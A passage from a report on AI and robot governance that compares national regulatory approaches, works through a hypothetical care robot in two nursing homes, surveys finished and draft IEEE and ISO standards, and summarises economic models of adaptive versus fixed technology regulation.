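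| Japan | Speeding up the development and use of AI while addressing public concern | A 2025 law that promotes AI, with no fines |
| India | Building trust while preferring innovation to restraint | Guidelines from 2025 that rely mostly on existing laws |
| Brazil | Protecting people's lives and fundamental rights | A bill with levels of risk, not yet law |

Policies vary too much within each country for national character to explain these differences. The British government preferred guidance for AI in general, but a year later it passed a binding statute for automated vehicles. In the United States, as Wa Nkongolo describes, a 2023 executive order set up safety testing led by federal agencies, and by 2025 policy was moving towards deregulation. The change of president in between is a more likely explanation than a change in American culture within two years.

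Brazil's bill has depended heavily on negotiations between parties, so its progress doesn't show how much Brazilians care about their rights. The Senate passed it in December 2024 after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between party blocs, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies delayed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the elections. The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

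Regional labels are even cruder. In *Towards Adaptive AI Governance*, Kulothungan and Gupta (2025) describe "Asia" as state-guided, but also note that China requires content controls while Japan and South Korea emphasise human-centred design. Official policy can also differ from public opinion. Chinese rules stress control, but most Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' survey wanted AI to have autonomy.

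### One care robot in two societies

Suppose a manufacturer sells the same care robot to nursing homes in two countries. At Cedar House, adult children usually share decisions about a parent's care, while at Harbour House residents normally decide alone.

| | Cedar House | Harbour House |
|---|---|---|
| Form of address | A respectful title, unless the resident prefers otherwise | First name, unless the resident prefers otherwise |
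| Changing the care routine | The robot asks the resident and then a relative she has named | The robot asks the resident |
| Health data | A named relative receives updates unless the resident objects | No relative receives updates unless the resident agrees |
| Risk of injury | Same limit | Same limit |
| Stopping the robot | The resident or anyone with her can stop it at any time | The resident or anyone with her can stop it at any time |
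| After an injury | Independent investigation and compensation | Independent investigation and compensation |

The robot has slightly less permitted autonomy at Cedar House because a change to the routine has to wait for two people. That rule should cover only decisions that can wait. If a resident has fallen, the robot should call a nurse immediately, even if her son hasn't answered his phone.

The settings in the first three rows are defaults, because some residents will disagree with the local custom. A woman at Cedar House may not want her son to know about her new diagnosis. She needs a private way to turn off the updates, because if the robot told her son she had done so, he could press her to turn them on again. Likewise, a resident of Harbour House may want her daughter to help with every decision.

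The last three rows protect people from physical harm and preserve their ability to respond when the robot harms them. Family customs don't justify accepting more injuries. The limit on force may still need to differ between homes, because it takes less pressure to injure frail residents than healthy ones. As with the gap between cars, the common protection is a limit on the risk of injury, and engineers can work out how much force keeps each home within it.

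A resident should also be able to stop the robot while it is lifting her, even if her son wants it to finish. An arm that went limp could drop her, so the robot has to stop by holding her securely and then lowering her. One country may handle compensation through courts and the other through an ombudsman, but in either case the resident needs someone independent of the nursing home and the manufacturer to hear her complaint.

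### Whether the capability frameworks have room for culture

Most frameworks for grading autonomous systems don't address local culture separately. ExxonMobil's reviewers could consider local expectations when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but the procedure includes no instruction to do so. Feng and colleagues' five user roles wouldn't determine whether the user at Cedar House is the resident, her son or both. Engin and Hand would let regulators set acceptable ranges for a machine's authority, and those ranges could differ between countries.

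Wybe Labs comes closest to making decisions locally, because it limits each grant to one site. But its conditions concern the robot's performance there, so a robot could meet all of them while consulting the wrong people.

Culture affects Ning and Ding's classification because the social score depends on how people treat the machine. They acknowledge that a companion robot might become deeply integrated into social life in one culture and very little in another. Their framework may therefore need "culturally calibrated assessment instruments" or separate benchmarks for each jurisdiction.

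Suppose residents of both homes depend equally on their robots, but people at Cedar House describe their feelings more warmly in questionnaires. Calibrating the questionnaire would correct this measurement error, so that equal dependence led to equal protection. But suppose residents at Cedar House really do depend more on the robot. A higher local benchmark would then keep the robot out of the stricter tier just because such attachment is common there, and the people who most needed protection would lose it. Regulators should therefore adjust the questionnaire before they consider moving the benchmark.

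Manufacturers could also exploit separate benchmarks. Ning and Ding already worry about "tier gaming", where a company might, for example, remove obvious social cues from a robot while making people just as attached to it. With separate benchmarks, a company could also argue for a high benchmark in each country where it wanted to avoid the stricter tier's duties.

### The dispute over universal rules

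Critics of local variation mainly fear that governments will use culture to excuse weak protection. Asian governments faced this criticism after their *Bangkok Declaration* of 1993, which called human rights universal but asked others to bear in mind regional particularities and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. The economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asian traditions contain arguments for freedom and tolerance as well as for order and discipline. A government that cites only order and discipline is therefore selecting the parts of its culture that suit it.

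More than 100 non-governmental organisations from the region met in Bangkok at about the same time and issued their own declaration. They welcomed cultural diversity but rejected customs that violate universal rights, including women's rights. The organisations and the governments came from the same countries but disagreed about what their cultures required. An official who tells a robot maker what "our culture" expects may likewise speak only for older men, a religious majority or the ruling party.

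The margin of appreciation has a similar weakness. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that international judges should give states little discretion when a majority restricts a minority, because the minority cannot easily protect itself through elections. In the nursing home, the same reasoning supports giving the most weight to residents who depart from the local custom, since the default already suits everyone else.

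Companies can also move their riskiest work to lenient places. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no testing permit. Uber took its cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. The same crash might have happened in California, and the two states differed more in policy than in culture. But a cultural exemption would also let companies move risky work to wherever the rules are looser.

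Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules of the place where people use a system, wherever its maker is based. The EU's AI Act does this for foreign companies that sell in the EU. This approach doesn't protect people in a country with few rules, so trials on public roads or in care homes need a common minimum standard, even if later rules vary.

The opposite complaint is that universal rules export one region's values. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that the planned Universal Declaration of Human Rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Today the concern is often the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread because global companies find it easier to follow one strict standard everywhere. People in Nairobi or Jakarta may therefore live under rules they had no vote on. Wa Nkongolo presents South Africa's emphasis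 on digital sovereignty and development as an alternative to copying the EU or the United States.

Defenders of universal rules can answer that people may have good reason to want a rule that was written elsewhere. A rule from Brussels, for example, could prevent a resident in another country from breaking a hip. People from outside the West also helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including Hansa Mehta of India, who helped change "all men" to "all human beings".

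This answer is convincing for injuries and emergency stops, but much less so for detailed rules about consent and privacy. One expert whom Oguine and colleagues interviewed complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. Lawmakers chose this approach, and another society could reasonably choose differently. Such choices need local debate, as critics of universal rules argue, and critics of local variation are right to distrust a government that claims an exemption without that debate.

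A fair procedure would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to weaken a common protection. A ministry that proposed lowering the safety requirement for care robots would have to show that the residents who bear the risk support the change, publish the views of those who don't, and let any resident refuse the robot without losing care. The ministry would not need such proof to change how the robot addresses residents.

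## What have IEEE and other standards bodies finished, and what is still in draft?

A ministry that regulates care robots can refer to a standard instead of writing every technical detail itself. A standard is a document agreed in a recognised standards body, and it is voluntary until a law or contract requires it. The ministry should first check that the standard is finished, because IEEE has many projects on autonomous systems, and drafts have numbers and titles much like those of published documents.

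### How IEEE makes a standard

Every project starts with a request for project authorisation, which IEEE calls a PAR. Nobody may work on the draft until the Standards Board of IEEE's Standards Association (IEEE SA) has approved the request, according to IEEE SA's *Initiating the Standards Development Process*. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets out what follows:

1. A working group writes the draft in meetings open to anyone interested. If it needs more than four years, its parent committee must request an extension, or the board may withdraw the project.
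2. IEEE invites people to join a ballot group. Members state their interest in the subject, for example as producers or users, and no category may make up more than a third of the group.
3. The group votes. For 60 days, anyone else can buy the draft and comment on it, but not vote.
4. The working group, or part of it, responds to the comments and sends substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the voters.
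5. The Standards Board decides whether to approve the result, and IEEE publishes it.

At least 75% of the ballot group must return a ballot, and fewer than 30% of those ballots may be abstentions. The draft then needs approval from 75% of those who vote yes or no, not counting objectors who give no reason. In a group of 100, a draft could pass with 40 votes in favour if 13 people objected with reasons, 22 abstained and 25 didn't vote.

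Project authorisation allows a group to work on a standard but does not guarantee that it will finish one. In mid-2026, for example, the board withdrew a project on protecting communications equipment at electricity sites.

IEEE's standards process produces documents of different strength. A standard in IEEE's narrow sense contains requirements, usually marked by the word "shall". A recommended practice describes what IEEE prefers and normally uses "should". IEEE SA defines a guide as a document that suggests alternatives without choosing between them. A nursing home that writes a standard into a purchase contract can hold the supplier to each "shall". If it used a recommended practice instead, it would have to make the recommendations mandatory in the contract.

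IEEE reviews each standard at least every ten years, which is a long time for a technology that changes within months. It can also issue a trial-use document, which users can comment on until it expires after three years. None of the published documents in the table below is labeled "trial-use" in its title.

### What was finished by mid-2026

The table combines three sources: IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*, which lists projects on the social implications of technology; IEEE SA (2026), which records the board's decisions from May and June 2026; and IEEE's pages on individual projects. A "P" before the number means the document is still a project. The year shown after the number is when the standard was approved, and it may be published later.

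| Number | Subject | Type | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000-2021 | Ethical concerns during system design | Standard | Published September 2021 |
| 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Standard | Published March 2022 |
| 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Standard | Published |
| 7014-2024 | Machines that detect or imitate emotion | Standard | Published June 2024 |
| 7014.1-2026 | Imitated empathy in AI "partners" | Recommended practice | Published |
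| 2890-2025 | Recording the origin of Indigenous peoples' data | Recommended practice | Published |
| 3119-2025 | Buying AI and automated decision systems | Standard | Published |
| 2863-2026 | How organisations govern AI | Recommended practice | Approved May or June 2026 |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and other autonomous systems | Standard | Draft, authorised June 2017 |
| P7017 | Human-robot interaction and governance | Recommended practice | Draft, authorised December 2022 |
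| P7022 | Trustworthy generative and agentic AI in companies | Standard | Draft |
| P7027 | Safety and trust in relationships with domestic robots | Recommended practice | Draft, authorised June 2026 |
| P7999 | Ethics oversight of AI projects | Standard | Draft, with two companion drafts on qualifying people and certifying organisations |
| P8000.1 | Assessing the trustworthiness of AI | Standard | First draft approved by its working group in April 2026 |
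| P3777 | Benchmarks for AI agents | Standard | Draft, authorised December 2025 |

P7008 had been in progress for more than nine years by August 2026. It covers "nudges", by which a machine subtly influences what people do or feel. An early summary, StandICT.eu's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, described benefits that depend on "cultural aspects of users". The current scope, in IEEE SA's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, doesn't mention culture. The standard would require organisations to produce documents showing that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm.

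P3777, the *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, is much newer. IEEE SA says it will define common tests and reporting rules, with yes-or-no measures where possible, but companies can't use it yet to choose between agents.

### IEEE 7000: from values to design requirements

IEEE 7000 took about five years to write. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* reports that the working group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots before IEEE approved the seventh draft. The international bodies ISO and IEC later adopted the text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). It gives a care robot for a nursing home as an example of a product suited to the standard.

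A manufacturer of such a robot would go through five processes:

1. **Context.** The team describes how the robot will work in the home and whom it will affect.
2. **Values.** Residents, staff and others say what good or harm they expect. The company's leaders then rank the values behind these answers.
3. **Requirements.** The team turns the values into "ethical value requirements", preferably specific enough to test.
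4. **Risk-based design.** For each requirement, engineers work out what could prevent the robot from meeting it and add a safeguard.
5. **Transparency.** The team records and communicates its decisions, so that an auditor can trace a feature back to the value it serves.

Suppose residents say they want to keep their dignity, which for them means nobody lifts them without asking. The requirement might be that the robot asks before each lift, in words the resident understands, and waits for an answer. A resident who is hard of hearing could miss the question, so engineers might also show it on a screen and have the robot call a nurse if the resident doesn't reply.

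*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how the team finds the values. (Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group.) Participants consider three questions: what would happen if many people used the system, how it would affect users' character over the long term, and which of the team's own principles it might put at risk. If the local culture has an ethical tradition that these questions leave out, the standard encourages the team to add a fourth question from it.

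Local values can affect even a one-sentence reply from an AI assistant. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa in the United States said it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. The first reply expresses compassion and the second toughness, and neither value is on the usual lists of AI principles.

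Spiekermann and Winkler worry that such lists can narrow what a team notices. In one exercise, students assessed a system that tracked older customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of principles considered privacy the main issue. A group that instead talked to customers in the shop found that the customers cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. Under the standard, the company then checks its ranking against laws and international agreements, which could move privacy back up. Local preferences therefore influence the design but don't override legal rights.

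The evidence for the method comes mostly from case studies by people who helped develop it. In three of them, each participant identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits. Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams find ten times as many potential harms with it as with ordinary methods. These figures show that the method produces longer lists of concerns, but not that the finished products harm fewer people.

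Teams must consider the values of the culture where people will use the system, but the company's leaders decide how to rank values. The standard states that following it can't guarantee an ethical product.

The standard gives capability no comparable role. Teams do a deeper risk analysis when health or security is at stake, when a system is particularly risky, or when a regulator demands it. A robot with a stronger arm or a better model would get stricter treatment only if the team recognised the new dangers. The standard is also harder to apply to products without a known context, so it would suit a company that builds a care robot around a general-purpose AI model better than the company that trained the model.

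### IEEE 7001: graded levels of transparency

The numbered levels in IEEE 7001 grade how much people can find out about a system, rather than what the system can do. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that preceded the published standard. The draft has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The paper's simplified versions for robots show how the levels differ between two of these groups.

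| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | The robot can explain what it just did | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
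| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log also gives reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but manufacturers can choose among the levels for users. A resident who wonders whether her care robot would get help if she fell might learn more from a level 4 answer than from a manual she won't read.

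A product complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A company could therefore call its robot compliant because it comes with a manual, even if the robot keeps no record that would help explain an accident. Winfield and colleagues consider such a bare claim misleading and want companies to state the level for every group.

An ethical risk assessment should guide the choice of levels. In one fictional example, a company designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. It aims no higher than level 3 for accident investigators, on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The company couldn't give that reason for a robot that planned its own work and learned on site. Capability can therefore affect the level a company chooses, but no capability threshold makes a higher level compulsory.

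The draft doesn't treat culture as a separate input either. It defines transparency as information in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder", which allows for local expectations such as those of the farmers who questioned a rain forecast. The levels depend only on whether a feature exists, so a robot could reach level 3 even if its users don't understand its explanations.

### P7017: compliance by design

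P7017 is about socially assistive robots, which help people mainly by interacting with them. Its method, "compliance by design", builds legal and ethical duties into a robot from the start instead of relying on enforcement after sale. IEEE SA's *Recommended Practice for Design-Centered Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) and Governance* lists the planned contents, including measures of behaviour, risk assessment, example cases, and ways to represent legal rules and the knowledge needed to apply them.

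A rule might allow a care robot to share a resident's health data only with her consent. Engineers might first record in the software that her heart rate is health data and that her daughter is a separate person. They could then block any message containing the heart rate until the robot has a valid consent on file. Testers would try to make the robot send the data without consent and count how often they succeeded.

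This method works best for rules with clear conditions. A duty to avoid making a resident "unduly dependent" is much harder to program, because people disagree about when dependence becomes excessive. The software would also need an update whenever the law changed, and a different set of rules for each country.

In a February 2025 interview with IEEE, the chair at the time presented this as a third way to keep up with technology, alongside the EU's risk-based law and Japan's voluntary guidelines. The group had formed subgroups on privacy, humanlike robots and healthcare, but it was still compiling a glossary and example cases more than two years after authorisation. The group's normal four-year limit ends in December 2026, so it will probably need an extension.

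The planned contents include no levels of capability. The group wants to study how views of robots differ between cultures, because this affects whether the public accepts them. That is a useful aim, but public acceptance is a poor test of whether a robot is good for people. Nursing home residents might readily accept a charming robot that tells their relatives too much about them.

P7027, the newer project on domestic robots, also focuses on relationships. IEEE SA's *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* lists risks such as emotional dependence and confusion between a robot and a human carer. Like Ning and Ding's middle tier, it would cover a simple robot that someone treats as a companion but not a much more capable factory machine.

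### Drafts that measure capability

Other IEEE projects do grade what machines can do. IEEE SA says P3704 would test robots and similar systems at three levels: single abilities such as perception, the integrated system, and practical tasks. It says P3426 would measure the perception, reasoning and learning of large AI models, using ideas from human IQ tests.

P3945.3 comes closest to connecting capability with oversight. It covers the classification and maturity of AI agents in factories, and IEEE SA mentions both capability declarations and governance over an agent's lifetime. IEEE authorised it only in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether a higher class will bring stricter checks. According to IEEE SA, P3931, which covers directories where agents can find one another, explicitly excludes trust scores and governance policies.

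Separate IEEE committees are developing measures of capability and rules about values. A regulator who wanted stricter oversight for robots that pass a certain test would still have to choose the threshold and the duties that follow.

### Certificates, humanoids and human-AI symbiosis

IEEE also runs a certification programme for people and organisations that work with AI. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd* describes criteria in four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A certificate could help a buyer identify a supplier that takes these issues seriously. But none of the four areas covers whether a robot can lift someone safely, so a nursing home would also need safety tests. IEEE promotes the programme as a global mark of trustworthy AI and has an interest in organisations using it.

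A humanoid robot standing on two legs has to keep balancing, so cutting its power may make it fall on someone. Older safety standards don't fully address this problem. In September 2025 an IEEE study group recommended new work on how to classify humanoids, test their stability and make their behaviour understandable to people nearby. The proposed classification is close to a system of capability tiers, because it includes physical abilities and complexity of behaviour and would help determine which standards apply to a robot.

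More than 60 people contributed to the IEEE study group's report on humanoid standards over more than a year. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, stresses that the report isn't a standard. The group's leader, Aaron Prather, expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would mean between March 2027 and September 2028.

IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society started an initiative on "human-AI symbiosis" in 2025, eight years after IEEE's earlier project on symbiotic autonomous systems. Its first workshop was in Vienna that October. Hou, Cain and Raza report in *R4 Trustworthy AI* that participants recommended a task force, trials in safety-critical fields such as healthcare and transport, and training and certification for engineers. They also wanted free or cheap standards for small companies. The workshop produced no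 standard, and its report doesn't propose levels of capability or a way to account for cultural context.

### Work at ISO, in Europe and in the United States

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations rather than products. To be certified, a company needs a system for managing AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The company must also consider its circumstances and the people with an interest in its work, so it could take local culture into account. A company with more capable systems may identify more risks, but the standard doesn't set a capability threshold at which particular safeguards become compulsory.

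Anthropic obtained a certificate under this standard in January 2025. The certificate confirms that the company has a management system, so it does not conflict with METR's criticism of the evidence about Anthropic's models in the company's 2026 risk report.

European harmonised standards have more legal weight. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for the AI Act on topics such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, but the work has run late. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

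The EU needs its own text partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The standard on oversight could be especially useful because it could help providers decide how much oversight Article 14 requires.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In February 2026, it added an initiative on standards for AI agents that focuses on security, identity and agents' ability to work together. Reliable identification would help a company control which files an agent may open, but someone still has to decide how much the agent may do without approval.

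The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an association of specialists in how people work with technology, has proposed a standard for testing people and AI together. Under the *Proposed Standard* (2025), testers would check whether people can achieve their goals with the system, whether they notice and respond when it is wrong, and whether its presence changes their own performance. Testing would continue after release as the system changes.

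This would address the weakness found in the supervision experiments. Assessors could, for example, make a care robot propose an unsafe lift and see whether the nurse refuses. The proposal excludes privacy, software security and tests of the AI alone, so a buyer would need other standards for those. A working group of 12 had prepared an outline by August 2025.

### Procedures, results and the people who decide

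*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards. It distinguishes standards that prescribe a process from those that set a result. For example, a process standard might require a robot maker to assess the risk of dropping a resident, while a results standard would set a maximum acceptable drop rate and let the maker decide how to meet it.

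Many AI standards prescribe a process, and companies can follow them superficially. Schiff notes that even technical documents on robustness and bias often set no numerical limits. IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 are open to this criticism, but IEEE 7001 is less so because an assessor can check whether a robot has a particular feature.

Companies can design a product to pass a results-based standard's test, and rare failures may take too long to measure, as with the emergency brake, whose test would have needed an impossible number of images. A process standard is also easier to use across cultures, because teams can follow the same steps and settle on different values. IEEE 7000 could therefore help teams decide how a care robot treats residents, alongside a common limit on injuries.

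Schiff also worries that when legislators leave the details to standards bodies, they hand power to groups that the public can't vote out and that industry may capture. IEEE's rule that no interest group may make up more than one third of a ballot group offers some protection, but it doesn't require a balance between countries or cultures. People choose their own category, and a ballot group with equal numbers of producers, users and academics would meet the limit even if they all lived in California.

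Small groups can decide much of what goes into a standard. The ballot group for IEEE 7000 had fewer than 80 members, about a quarter of whom had also belonged to the working group that wrote it. All ten invited speakers at the symbiosis workshop represented organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada or Germany. P7017 has a broader membership, with voting members from Japan, the United States, India, Britain, Malaysia and Brazil in early 2025, though they have struggled to find meeting times that suit all their time zones.

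Language is another barrier, since IEEE's drafts, ballots and comments must all be in English. Participants are also mostly unpaid. A care worker in Jakarta may know more than an engineer about how residents respond to a robot, but she would need good English and free time to contribute. IEEE could reach more people like her by paying for translation and holding local consultations before a ballot.

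Some recent documents have drawn on a wider range of views. The recommended practice on Indigenous data covers how to record the data's origin, which communities need to know before they can control its use. A workshop connected with the work on AI partners advised people to examine their own ethical assumptions about technology before judging a system (IEEE, 2024). It also noted that some people see empathy and emotion in things as well as in humans. A designer who knows this may be less quick to treat a resident's affection for her robot as a mistake.

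## When does theory favour an adaptive rule over a fixed one?

A health ministry can write a limit for care robots that stands until someone proposes an amendment, or schedule revisions from the start. Economists have modelled this choice for a regulator who must decide how widely people may use a new technology before anyone knows whether it is safe. In their models, the value of revising a rule depends mainly on what the regulator learns between versions.

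### Precision and change are separate choices

People who ask for flexible regulation may want a broad principle instead of a precise limit, or a rule that officials revise as evidence comes in. The ministry can do either, both or neither.

| | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | A nurse must approve every lift above 50 kilograms | The same rule, but the inspectorate recalculates the weight every two years from reported injuries |
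| Broad | Robots must handle residents safely | The same principle, but the inspectorate must publish a new interpretation every two years, based on reported injuries |

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is an influential economic analysis of the choice between rules and principles. (Kaplow calls principles "standards", which are unrelated to IEEE's standards.) Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a judge or regulator decides what a principle requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to interpret and apply each time, so they suit situations that come up often. Suppose officials need 2,000 hours to work out a safe lifting limit, or 20 hours to judge each disputed lift under a principle. If applying the limit takes almost no time, the rule takes less time overall once there are more than 100 disputes. People are also more likely to follow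 a rule, because they can find out more easily what it requires.

The wording of a law matters less than what people can predict from it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a vague ban on hazardous substances. If everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study, the ban works almost like a rule that lists the study's results. A duty to build "safe" robots would become similarly precise if everyone knew which technical standard the inspectors used.

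Kaplow also notes that careful case-by-case decisions matter more for licences, because a licence concerns future conduct and the decision directly determines what happens next. Whether the applicant could have predicted the decision matters less. Permission for an autonomous system is often a licence, which weakens the argument for settling every detail in advance.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare rules with principles for regulating the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rules give companies more certainty, treat them formally alike and make compliance easier to check, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes. Principles need fewer updates and leave companies free to invent better safety measures, but they cost more to enforce and can lead to arbitrary decisions.

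For now, they recommend mostly principles, with regulators and outside experts closely watching how companies apply them. Governments should build up their own expertise in the meantime and write more specific rules as good practice emerges. Reporting duties could be specific from the start, because governments already know roughly what to ask for. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Detailed requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator relied more on principles.

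This advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. These assumptions all fit a large AI company better than a small robot manufacturer. Engineers can measure how much pressure injures a frail person, so a ministry has little reason to leave that limit vague.

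A broad principle alone does not oblige anyone to look at new evidence, so it is not an adaptive rule. The two are easy to confuse because a principle's practical meaning can change while its text stays the same.

### A ten-year permission with and without a trial

A small illustrative example shows what a duty to look at evidence can be worth. Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. At full scale, a good technology brings society 10 units of benefit a year, and a bad one costs it 30. If the regulator permits the technology for ten years, the average result is

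10 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 20.

Alternatively, the regulator allows it at one-tenth scale for a year, finds out whether it is good, and then permits or bans it for the other nine years. The average result is

0.1 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) + 9 × 0.8 × 10 = 72.2.

The trial gives up 1.8 units in the first year but avoids nine years of harm if the technology is bad. Its value falls quickly as it fails to detect more bad technologies.

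| Policy | Average value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Permission from the start | 20 |
| Trial that reveals the truth | 72.2 |
| Trial that misses half of the bad cases | 45.2 |
| Trial that teaches nothing, followed by permission | 18.2 |

If the trial catches a share *c* of the bad cases, it is worth 18.2 + 54*c*. With these numbers, it is better than immediate permission if it catches more than one bad case in 30. It has to catch more if it also raises false alarms. A trial that missed half of the bad cases would be worse than permission if it also led the regulator to ban more than 35% of the good ones.

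In the example, a full-scale launch is worth 74, slightly more than the small trial, if the regulator learns the truth after a year and can then ban the technology completely. Starting small is better only if a ban might fail. If there is a 50% chance that nobody can withdraw a bad technology, so that it continues at whatever scale it has reached, the full-scale launch is worth 47 and the small trial 69.5. Reviews are valuable because the regulator learns something, but the case for starting slowly depends on some decisions being hard to reverse.

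### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this kind of irreversibility across a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the model calls a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

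In this model people learn simply by waiting. Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster will ever come, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. As long as nothing happens, the probability changes according to

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with *μ* at 20% and *λ* at 0.05, so a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

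A sector should adopt the technology once its potential damage is below a threshold *L*. Rearranged, their formula is

*L* = *α* + (*ρ* − *gₙ*) × [(*α* − e^(−*q*)) / (*μλη*) − e^(−*q*) / (*ρ* − *gₒ*)].

The terms are:

- *α*, how well the new technology suits production
- *q*, the new technology's lead in quality over the old one, on a logarithmic scale
- *η*, the chance that a sector cannot switch back
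- *ρ*, the rate at which society discounts the future
- *gₙ* and *gₒ*, the growth rates of the new and old technologies

The first fraction in the brackets compares today's gain from switching with the risk of getting stuck. The second is the value of the old technology's output, which a stuck sector would lose. As *μ* falls, the first fraction grows, so the threshold rises and more sectors should switch.

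In their numerical example, possible damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors could not switch back. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the technology:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. Society adopts the better technology more slowly because the damage from a disaster also grows faster, and because a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little when future benefits are growing quickly. If potential damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

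These results depend heavily on how people learn. With the slower-growing technology, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years, yet people become more confident in its safety throughout that time. That is plausible for a misuse that researchers can discover in a laboratory, but much less so for a care robot, whose dangers may appear only when it lifts real people. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could teach people more or increase the risk, and that nobody knows the right values for their parameters.

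In the model, companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this by charging each sector for the expected harm it would cause others. The tax would rise as the technology improved and fall as a disaster became less likely. It would eventually fall to zero only if people learned about the danger faster than the technology grew (*λ* > *gₙ*).

A single tax for all sectors may not be enough, because the most harmful use of a technology may do little harm to the company using it. Disinformation, for example, damages democracy but is profitable for social media companies. In such cases, it can help to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. This has been called a regulatory sandbox, though it is closer to a list of permitted uses than to a supervised trial.

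In this economy, confidence grows along a predictable path unless there is a disaster, so a legislature could in principle write the whole timetable on the first day. The law would open sectors in a set order and stop if a disaster occurred. An adaptive rule can therefore leave officials very little discretion.

### Quotas for a firm that knows more than its regulator

In that model, everyone has the same information. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) instead study a company that learns privately as it develops a technology. The company cannot undo what it has developed, and the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

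A conflict of interest arises if the company in the earlier example gains 10 units a year from a good technology but bears only 5 of the 30 units of harm from a bad one. The company wants to continue as long as the technology is more than one-third likely to be good, but society should continue only if that probability is above three-quarters. If the company is 60% confident after private tests that the technology is good, it continues, although society can expect to lose 6 units a year. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism".

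Their solution is a fixed fee and a hard quota. The company pays *F* to take part, may then develop the technology up to scale *K* at no further charge, and may not go beyond it. Let *p* be the initial probability that the technology is good, and let *U*(*p*, *x*) and *V*(*p*, *x*) be the expected payoffs to the company and to society at scale *x*. The regulator chooses *K* to maximise

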